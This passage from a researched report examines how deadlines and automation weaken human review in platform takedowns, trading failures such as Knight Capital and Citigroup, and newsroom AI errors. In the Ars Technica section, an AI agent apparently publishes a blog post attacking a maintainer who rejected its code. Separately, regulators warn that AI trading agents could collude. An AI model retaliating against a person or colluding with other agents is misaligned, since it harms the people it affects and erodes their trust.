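where a is the number of orders that arrive each hour. If she may miss the deadline only once in a thousand orders, she can accept 14.8 orders an hour under a 36-hour limit, 12.7 under a three-hour limit and 8.1 under a one-hour limit. With one hour, she would have to be idle almost half the time. Larger teams need proportionally less slack, but somebody must also be on duty at night. A company that doesn't want to pay for this has a reason to let software comply instead.

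The burden depends on the number of orders as well as the deadline. European authorities had issued about 350 one-hour orders by the end of 2023, and the regulation doesn't let them require platforms to use automated tools. India issued about 195,000 orders in five months, according to The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, and its rules require large platforms to automate part of the work.

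### What happened in India

To meet the three-hour limit, Meta reportedly connected its systems to Sahyog, the government portal that carries takedown notices, so that software removes the content without employee review. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) and The Wire's *Between March and July Govt Issued a Blocking Order Every 68 Seconds* both describe this, but they rely on other reports and may not be independent. If the account is right, it is the most direct evidence here that a short deadline led a platform to drop human review.

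The number of orders probably didn't force Meta to automate its takedowns. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) cites government figures showing that agencies sent about 298,000 web addresses to all platforms between March and July 2026, or 81 an hour. At four minutes each, five or six reviewers on duty could keep up on average. At half an hour each, it would take about 41. Meta would need several times as many employees to cover nights, bursts and India's many languages, but a company of its size could afford them.

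Liability may matter more than workload. A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its "safe harbour", the legal protection against being held responsible for users' posts, but it faces no comparable penalty for wrongly removing a harmless post such as a birthday greeting.

Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, about 130 times the 41,357 it restricted in the previous six months. The February amendments shortened the 36-hour takedown deadline and also required large platforms to find and remove "exactly identical" copies of content that authorities had ordered them to take down. *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta attributes the increase to this copy detection and says the volume of legal requests didn't cause it. Requiring copy detection might have produced much the same rise even under the 36-hour deadline.

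The totals can't measure wrongful removal either. In Indonesia, for example, Meta restricted 20.6 million items in the same period, but says more than 20 million of them concerned alleged illegal gambling.

The evidence of wrongful removal in India comes mostly from people who lost posts. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party has sued Meta and the government over restrictions on a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute, among other posts. Its petition argues that the posts share only the name or photograph of the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi. Meta says its system detects "100% identical copies". Some of the posts later came back, which suggests that at least those restrictions were mistakes. Sinha also describes restrictions on a political cartoonist's account and on a legal news site's videos about Supreme Court proceedings. These cases make it hard to believe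 that the system catches only what authorities ordered removed, but they don't show how often it makes mistakes. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the Delhi High Court adjourned the case until 18 January.

Users who want to appeal get little information about the decision. According to the petition, Meta's notices mentioned only an automated system and legal requirements, without citing any order. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) explains that India's rules don't require anyone to tell users about takedown orders, though a High Court has held that notice is essential to natural justice. Under these conditions, a low reversal rate would be very weak evidence that the takedowns were correct.

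Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Indian government told Meta not to leave moderation solely to AI, warning that keyword-based takedowns can remove legitimate posts. The February amendments also require "appropriate human oversight" of the automated tools. As with the EU's AI Act, a platform could argue that periodic checks of the tool meet this requirement, even if nobody looks at posts before the tool removes them.

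### The case for short deadlines

Slow review also harms people. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the video within 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. A moderator who opened each copy in turn would have been far too late. When someone's intimate images are circulating, more people can save them every hour, and removing the original doesn't remove those copies. Bluesky's median delay of 10.8 days for labelling a threat suggests how long human review can take when no deadline applies.

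Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, provides a way to estimate what is lost when a check comes late. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who have usually disagreed with each other agree that it is helpful. This guards against partisan notes, but collecting the ratings takes time.

In a 2025 study of about 40,000 posts, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note reduced a post's reposts by about 46% and its views by about 14% after the note appeared. Over the post's whole lifetime, though, the reductions were under 12% and under 6%. By these estimates, roughly three quarters of the reposts and about 60% of the views that a post would have received without a note came before the note appeared. A note that had the same effect from the first minute would have prevented about four times as many reposts.

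X began letting AI systems propose notes in 2025, which can shorten the writing stage. People still have to rate the notes, and extra drafts divide the same raters' attention. Faster notes would also have to be accurate, because a wrong note shown in the first minute would reach people who would have seen the post without it under the slower system.

Deadlines and automation make most sense when a person has already judged the content and software only has to recognise copies, as with the Christchurch video. They are riskier when the meaning depends on context, because a news report can contain the same clip as a post that celebrates the attack. Legal deadlines start when an order or request arrives, however old the post is. Cutting the limit from 36 hours to three can stop much of the spread of a post that an authority notices within minutes. When a post is several weeks old, most of the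 people who will ever see it probably already have, so giving a reviewer 33 more hours would do little harm.

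## What trading investigations show about warnings and limits

Official investigations of two trading failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, show what people saw and did in much more detail than platform records do. In both cases, the software followed fixed rules rather than using a modern AI model, and a person made the original mistake. The software then acted on that mistake faster than its supervisors could react.

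### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the router's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

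The fault dated back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight's staff wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the software switch that had once turned it on. They installed the new code over several days, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation.

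At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The problem was that nobody had the job of reading them, rather than a lack of review capacity, since one person reading one email could have started an investigation. The message would also have been easy to dismiss, because it named a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier and "disabled" sounds harmless.

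When the market opened, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff saw a large position building at the open. The account that held it had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The main monitoring tool, PMON, relied entirely on people watching it. It generated no alerts about the firm's exposure and didn't display the limits, so users had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large position came from.

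Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that pace the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to react. A person could still have prevented most of the damage. Assuming a steady pace, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept the positions to about $740 million.

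Instead, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The 97 emails named the faulty function, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem even after trading began. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

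### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority investigated the Citigroup case. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the bank's systems, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds details about the warnings and earlier incidents.

A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building baskets of orders was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

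The trader did check the value before continuing, but in a field that depended on a price feed that was down. The system had substituted a price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended trade. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. This step resembles the weak form of automation bias, since the trader relied on one automated figure without looking at the others. The later steps are evidence about overridden warnings rather than trust in automated advice, because the trader had made the original error and the warnings were correct.

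At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. Hard blocks, which the user cannot override, produced 65 of the warnings, and soft blocks, which the user can override, produced the rest. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and picked the second without scrolling through the list.

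One of the soft blocks had a threshold of $100 million for the total value of a basket. Its warning appeared, but at the bottom of the list, and without market data it showed only that the system could not find the total.

A second pop-up then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended trade, and the trader clicked "OK" to give final confirmation. The long list helps to explain the first click, but this figure was in a short table that needed no scrolling. The trader may have treated this confirmation as a formality after already seeing a number that matched the plan.

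An algorithm began selling shares at 8:56:40, on a schedule that spread the orders over the rest of the day. A major European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's booking. The screen should have shown a position of about plus $1.1 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was changing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it nearly £62 million in total.

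### What stopped the $444 billion

| Check, in order | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Soft blocks, which the trader overrode | 0 | $0 |
| Final confirmation, which the trader accepted | 0 | $0 |
| Rejections by the trading system, due to missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
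| Two monitoring teams | 0 | $0 |
| The trader's cancellation at 9:10:30 | 42 | Nearly all of $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket's value, and the trader's cancellation stopped most of the rest. Only 0.3% reached the market, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

The table somewhat overstates the effect of the automatic controls, because it credits each stopped order entirely to the first check that stopped it. If the system had not suspended the 242 orders, the trader's cancellation would still have stopped much of their value from being sold, since the algorithm was selling slowly. A person could help only because of that slow schedule. If the system had sent all $189 billion to exchanges at once, a cancellation 14 minutes later would have achieved little.

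The automatic controls were also poorly matched to this error. The hard block on value stopped any single order above $2 billion, but the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. The system suspended most of the 242 orders because it was sending messages too quickly, not because of their size. A control that reacted to price moves suspended only eight orders. Staff had loosened its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

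A hard block on total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had none until Citigroup added one 11 days after the incident.

### Why the monitoring teams missed it

The team that normally watched internal orders was on scheduled leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the selling began, it had handed over to a desk that usually looked after outside clients' orders. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on the covering desk's monitoring system, which also showed that they all came from one trader. The desk didn't escalate them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and phoning other trading desks and checking news services to find the cause.

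The error set off the alerts and the client calls at the same time, so it added to the workload of the people who were supposed to catch it. A team sized for an average morning would be most overloaded during such an error, when its attention mattered most.

The other monitoring team had too little information. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, so the remaining eight did not show how large the problem was. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. Having received no answer, it followed up four hours later.

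The trader received 711 warnings and one of the teams saw only eight alerts, but both needed to know that a single basket was worth $444 billion. Filtering reduces the number of items to review but can remove the pattern that makes them important. Adding the orders together would also have reduced the number of items, without hiding their combined size.

### When a soft block makes sense

Firms use soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed after a moment's thought, because many unusual orders are legitimate. A desk with a $100 million threshold may sometimes need to sell $150 million. A hard block would force the trader to find someone with authority to lift the limit while prices moved.

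A trader can override a warning with the same click whether an order is slightly over the limit or thousands of times over it. If most warnings are for orders slightly over the limit, traders have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. This problem is related to the approval fatigue described among users of AI agents. A firm can keep the flexibility of warnings and still prevent the worst errors by combining them with hard blocks. With a warning at $100 million and a hard block at $4 billion, the trader could decide about any order in between but could not send one for $444 billion.

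How well a hard block works also depends on who can change it. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders at Citigroup made 985 changes, about 70 a month, to a maximum-value setting in another system without the required approval. A trader who can raise a limit that easily can in effect override it, even if the firm calls it a hard block.

People with good intentions can also work around a limit. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares in one company, which required the bank to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. An employee saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares. The second part missed the close, and nobody noticed the rejected sale until afterwards. The unmatched purchase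 pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The monitoring software in that case did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through the alerts in sequence. The employee responded quickly to an alert and addressed the problem it described, but had no information about the other half of the trade. Better information would probably have helped more than faster human attention.

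### The errors that nobody investigates

Regulators investigate failures, so their cases can't show how often warnings succeed. Suppose traders mistype 1,000 baskets in a year and a warning prompts them to cancel 990. If investigators look only at the remaining ten, they will find an overridden warning in every case. They might conclude that warnings are useless, even though the warnings worked 99% of the time.

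Few failures lead to a published account. The Citigroup case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the regulator. Yet the PRA found that Citigroup had been breaking those rules since April 2018. Firms usually don't disclose small losses or mistakes that a colleague caught in time.

The 97 emails at Knight look like an obvious clue in hindsight because the SEC knew which fault to look for. Staff that morning would have had to pick them out from any other automated messages they received, and would have needed a reason to think they mattered.

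A few cases are enough to establish that a $4 billion hard block would have stopped a $444 billion basket, or that a monitoring tool with no connection to order entry could not have stopped Knight's router. But they can't show that traders usually ignore soft blocks, or that human monitoring usually fails. They also don't measure the downsides of hard blocks, including good trades that a firm loses or delays. Firms could estimate much of this by having their order systems log how often traders cancel an order after a warning, how often they override the warning, and how many of the orders they send anyway turn out to be mistakes.

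Knight had an earlier, smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data for live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Smaller incidents like this are more common than disasters and probably give a better picture of how controls usually perform, but outsiders rarely learn about them unless a disaster follows.

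### A false tweet and a real fall in prices

In the Knight and Citigroup cases, a computer could have detected the problem by comparing an order with a limit. A false news report is harder to catch this way because its size and format may be normal.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account. At 1:07 p.m. they posted, "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." Major US share indexes lost about 1% within minutes, and Reuters estimated that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, as KQED (2013) reported. Prices then recovered almost as quickly.

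AP staff responded quickly by the standards of journalism, disclosing the hack within ten minutes. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). But Newsday (2013) noted that most US markets had already fallen by the time the White House denied the report. It put the S&P 500's fall and recovery at about five seconds, much faster than other accounts suggest. By any of these accounts, traders who waited for an official denial would have missed the fall.

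Traders with access to AP's own news wire had a quicker way to check the message. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that it never appeared on the wire, where a story of that size almost certainly would have run. A trader could have noticed its absence in seconds, but if the story were true and everyone else were already selling, even that delay would mean selling at a worse price. That loss corresponds to the cost of delay in the queueing models.

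It isn't clear how much of the selling came from people and how much from software reacting to the words. Fortune (2013) explained that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters already sold news in a form that trading algorithms could read. Algorithms can also sell when prices fall, without reading any news, so a few early sales may have been enough to set off others. The $136.5 billion was a temporary fall in market value, and investors who didn't trade during the dip ended up roughly where they had started.

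### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

Regulators have responded to fast trading mainly by requiring controls that don't depend on someone noticing a problem in time. The simplest is an automatic limit applied to each order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

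The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when its router failed. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied, after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The review did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A list of existing controls doesn't show which ones are missing, and a checklist test under the EU's AI Act has the same weakness. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate, but by mistake it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

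A kill switch cancels all of a firm's or an algorithm's outstanding orders at once. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Unlike an order limit, it often needs a person to decide when to use it. That decision can be hard because disconnecting a router also stops the customers' orders it is handling correctly, and cancelling half of a hedge can leave a firm exposed. At Knight, staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have removed that decision, but it would also have led to some unnecessary shutdowns.

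A trading halt stops trading in one share or across the whole market, which gives people time to find out what is happening. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and they have separate pauses for individual shares that move too sharply. The fall after the false tweet was about 1%, far too small to trigger the market-wide pause. A threshold low enough to catch that fall would also stop trading on many days when the bad news was real, so regulators have to accept that some false stories will move prices before anyone corrects them.

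These controls suit problems a computer can detect by measuring quantities such as size, price and speed. A campaign could cap the number of messages its system sends in an hour. This would limit how far a misquotation spreads, but the cap would treat accurate and inaccurate messages alike.

### What regulators say about AI trading agents

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI in markets since 2025. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee that oversees the UK's financial stability, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

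In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. She suggested that firms may need more sophisticated governance and accountability (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026) describes the speech as a change from the Bank's years of insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

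Trading firms still seem cautious. Breeden said they mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while, though they have an obvious interest in that prediction.

A survey by the Bank and the FCA, published in October 2026, gives a broader picture of financial firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports how much freedom the respondents gave their AI agents:

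| Role of the agents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row, and the figures aren't specific to trading. The label "people control", like "in the loop", could cover both careful reviews and approvals as quick as the Citigroup trader's second click.

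In December 2026, Switzerland's financial regulator urged firms to govern autonomous AI more tightly, control which systems it can access and monitor what it does, according to EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026).

The Bank's main worry about markets is herding, in which many agents respond to the same news in the same way. If 50 firms' agents each sold $100 million of shares after a false headline, they would sell $5 billion in total, even though every order could be within its firm's limits. A reviewer at one firm would see only a reasonable response to alarming news. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's committee raised this possibility in November and said that agents could strain markets even when each one works as intended.

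The Bank is studying the problem in simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden said the simulations could also explore whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule. Regulators would still have to decide what should trigger such a switch and whether a person must approve its use.

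## What published errors and surveys show about review in newsrooms

Outsiders usually learn about an AI error in a news story from a correction of a few sentences, sometimes followed by an apology from the reporter. No regulator reconstructs the mistake from the newsroom's logs, as the SEC did with Knight Capital's. Published corrections and apologies can show how a check failed, but not how often checks fail, because newspapers correct few of their mistakes. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, asked people who had appeared in local stories in 14 US newspapers whether the stories were accurate, and reported in 2005 that they had found errors in 61% of them. In a later study, he found that newspapers had corrected only about 2% of the articles with factual errors. Errors were common before newsrooms used language models, so a list of AI errors doesn't by itself show that AI-assisted stories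 are worse than others.

How long an editor has to check depends on the kind of automation.

| Kind of automation | Time to check before readers see it | Who can correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft that a person edits | Minutes to months | The newsroom |
| Live summary or alert | Seconds to a few minutes | The newsroom, after the fact |
| Another company's AI summary of a published story | None | The other company |

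### Drafts that people had time to check

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to put the supplement together for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), he produced it in February and the paper printed it on 15 May. That left about three months to look up the 15 titles in a bookseller's catalogue, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour.

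Everyone who handled the list seems to have relied on someone else to check it. Buscaglia admitted that he hadn't vetted it properly, and the Inquirer's newsroom did not edit the supplement. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* reports that, according to the Sun-Times's owner, nobody at the paper reviewed it, because the paper assumed that King Features had an editorial process. Readers exposed the invented books on social media about two days after the Sun-Times printed them. The papers could delete the supplement from their digital editions, but they could not remove the printed copies already in people's homes.

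The evidence of time pressure in this case is indirect. Buscaglia told The Atlantic that publishers wanted a lot of content and knew that "I can't write 48 stories" (Miller, 2025, *The Atlantic takes a look at the Sun-Times AI fiasco*). The Sun-Times had also recently lost a fifth of its editorial staff, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). As with the 97 emails at Knight, nobody was responsible for checking the supplement. The staff cuts can't explain this, since the paper had not reviewed King Features supplements before the cuts either.

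Time pressure is better documented at Ars Technica, a technology news site. On Friday 13 February 2026, it published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains open-source software. An AI agent had apparently written a blog post attacking him after he rejected its code. The story included quotes attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written.

One of the two reporters, Benj Edwards, took the blame. Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards said he was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep when he tried an AI tool that was supposed to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. When the tool failed, he said, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He also said he had been rushing to finish, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls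 Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

Shambaugh pointed out the false quotations, and Ars Technica withdrew the story the same day. Its editor-in-chief apologised on the Sunday, and Edwards lost his job by the end of the month. Edwards's account is the only evidence that he was rushed, and he gave it while under heavy criticism, though nobody seems to have disputed it. Searching the blog post for a quoted sentence takes a few seconds, so a tight deadline would not have prevented the check, but illness and haste probably made him less likely to think of it. Edwards covered AI for a living, but his expertise did not prevent the error.

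The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later. In an article on 14 April 2026, it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative opposition, calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats", a word he had not used in the speech. According to the editors' note reproduced by Willison (2026), an AI had summarised his views and put the summary in quotation marks, and "the reporter should have checked".

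Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* describes how a reader questioned the quotation on Bluesky the day after publication. The Times corrected it on 1 May, 17 days after the article appeared. It isn't clear when anyone at the paper saw the reader's message. The Times has not blamed a deadline, and the article attributed the remark to a speech from the previous month, so time pressure is only an assumption. The case closely resembles the campaign example of the misquoted candidate, where a complaint seemed likely within hours. The complaint to the Times did come quickly, but a campaign that took 17 days to send a correction could easily send it after election day.

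### When people did read the draft

In those three cases, people skipped the check that mattered, but the Sacramento Bee published an error despite a review. The Bee's owner, McClatchy, has an AI tool that rewrites its journalists' stories for different audiences. In April 2026, the paper used it on an article about sexual assault allegations against a congressman. The new version confused the experiences of different accusers, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version before publication and missed the error.

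These reporters knew the material better than any other reviewer could have. CJR suggests that they may have missed the error because the tool adds a layer of checking to their usual work, but it gives no figures on how long they had. Their familiarity with the material might also have led them to read the correct version into an ambiguous sentence. McClatchy disputes that it was an error. It says its journalists confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor later changed a line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to. The paper did not publish a correction, so a count of corrections would not include this case.

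Several rounds of editing can miss problems with an article's sources. In September 2026, Science magazine removed an article it had published three months earlier because it had discovered that the writer had impersonated a real freelance journalist and had apparently used AI. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases, that the draft had gone through several rounds of editing. The editors improved the clumsy writing but did not catch that two of the quotations had come from other writers' published stories.

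Two cases also give the number of articles checked, which makes it possible to estimate how often errors got through. In late 2022, the technology site CNET published 77 short financial explainers drafted by AI. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After an outsider found errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53%. Only a few needed substantial changes, while others had problems such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. The articles made up about 1% of the site's output over the period, which doesn't suggest that volume overwhelmed the editors. However, CNET didn't audit its human-written articles in the same way, and given Maier's 61% figure, they might also have contained many errors.

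In the other case, a single author published without an editor. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis in Ireland, wrote a newsletter about journalism and used several chatbots to summarise reports for it. A journalist at NRC, a Dutch newspaper owned by Mediahuis, found quotations that he could not verify in 15 of the 53 posts. The Irish Examiner's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist over AI-generated quotes in newsletter* reports that Vandermeersch had urged colleagues to keep humans in charge of AI, and that he conceded his own oversight had fallen short. He had noticed invented quotations in two posts in late 2025 but did not correct them at the time.

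Some publishers now produce articles so quickly that finding time to review them is a problem. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the business site published at least 52 articles, about 20,000 words, under one byline on 8 October 2026. If one person handled all of them in an eight-hour day, each article got about nine minutes, including the time to choose the subject and publish the text. Checking each for four minutes would take about three and a half hours, which is possible if AI does nearly all the writing. Checking each for ten minutes would take more than the whole day. Waugh does not report how Quartz reviews the articles or how many contain errors, so the example does not show that its review fails.

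### Live summaries and alerts

In 2024, Politico, a US political news organisation, published live AI summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate prominently on its homepage, without human editing. In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that this had broken Politico's contract with its journalists, which required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found factual errors in the summaries that Politico had not corrected, and wrote that if the aim was speed at the expense of accuracy, "AI is the clear winner". NewsGuild is the union that won the case, so its summary may be selective, but it quotes the ruling directly.

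A deadline of minutes could explain why no editor read a summary before it went out, but not why the errors stayed up. Politico had also posted the summaries outside its normal publishing system, which presumably made them easier for editors to overlook. The same ruling covered a tool that wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers. No editor reviewed these reports, which contained what the arbitrator called "glaring errors". NABET-CWA's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO* reports that Politico later agreed to shut down that tool and not to revive the live summaries.

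Older forms of automated reporting have a much better record, even though people often didn't read each story. In 2014 the Associated Press (AP) began using software to turn companies' financial results into short articles. Its output rose from about 300 earnings stories a quarter to about 3,000. At first, staff checked every story and reported errors to the software's developer. After a few months, AP began publishing the stories without human review, and it said they contained far fewer errors than the ones its reporters had written.

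Spending four minutes checking each of 3,000 stories would take 200 hours a quarter. AP could avoid most of that work because its software filled fixed templates with figures from a database, so an editor who corrected a template removed the mistake from every later story. Correcting a language model's article does not guarantee that later ones will be accurate, because the model writes each one from scratch and can invent a quotation even after 52 articles without errors.

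Templates fail when their designers did not foresee something in the data. Andreas Graefe, in a 2016 guide to automated journalism, describes an AP story from July 2015 that reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year. The price had more than doubled, but the software had not accounted for a stock split that replaced each share with seven.

The Los Angeles Times had a similar problem with Quakebot, a program that writes short reports from US Geological Survey earthquake alerts. In 2014, a journalist looked over its report of a real earthquake and published it within minutes. In June 2017, Geological Survey staff corrected the recorded location of a 1925 earthquake in Santa Barbara and accidentally set off a new alert. The Times sent out an automated tweet about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake and soon deleted it. The alert was dated 2025, eight years in the future.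 An attentive editor might have noticed the date, but a line of code that rejected future dates would also have blocked the alert, without delaying genuine reports. Like the false AP tweet that moved share prices, the alert came from a source that people normally had good reason to trust.

### Summaries that the newsroom never sees

In late 2024, Apple introduced an iPhone feature that used AI to condense several notifications into one. The summaries appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps. One, under the BBC's name, falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a US health insurance executive, had shot himself. Others falsely said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which he had not yet played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*.

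The BBC's editors could not have caught these errors however much time they had, because Apple's software generated the summaries after the BBC had sent its alerts. Nor could they issue a correction through the feature. The BBC complained to Apple in December, and Apple suspended summaries for news apps about a month later, in January 2025. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes an Apple spokesperson promising improvements in a future update. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, blamed a rush to release the feature. This does not show that reviewers at Apple were short of time, because no person was supposed to approve individual summaries.

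Apple brought the news summaries back later in 2025 with a notice that they may change the meaning of a headline and that users should verify the information. This leaves the review to readers, who can check a summary by opening the original story. But people use summaries to avoid opening every story, and the experiments on warnings give little reason to expect that many readers will check.

### What journalists say about checking

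Surveys of journalists provide better evidence about how much they use AI than about how carefully they check it. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports that 56% of the 1,004 UK journalists surveyed in the second half of 2024 used AI for work at least weekly. According to key findings listed by Thäsler-Kordonouri, one of the researchers, the most common uses were routine language tasks. About 49% used AI at least monthly for transcripts or captions and 33% for translation, while 16% used it to generate parts of articles such as headlines. 15% said they had used it to write a first draft.

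A false transcript or translation can be more dangerous than a bad draft because, as in the campaign example, a reviewer who compares the finished text with that transcript or translation won't find the error. Another 12% of journalists used AI at least monthly for fact-checking, verification or assessing sources, so in some newsrooms AI already does part of the reviewer's work.

Neil Thurman, another of the researchers, told Press Gazette that the heaviest AI users seemed to feel "more bogged down by low-level tasks", including checking AI output. This fits CJR's explanation of the Sacramento Bee error. The survey can't establish that AI caused the extra chores, since journalists with the most routine work may also use AI most. Lack of training may be another obstacle. Only 32% of respondents said their newsroom provided AI training, according to Digital Content Next, a publishers' association.

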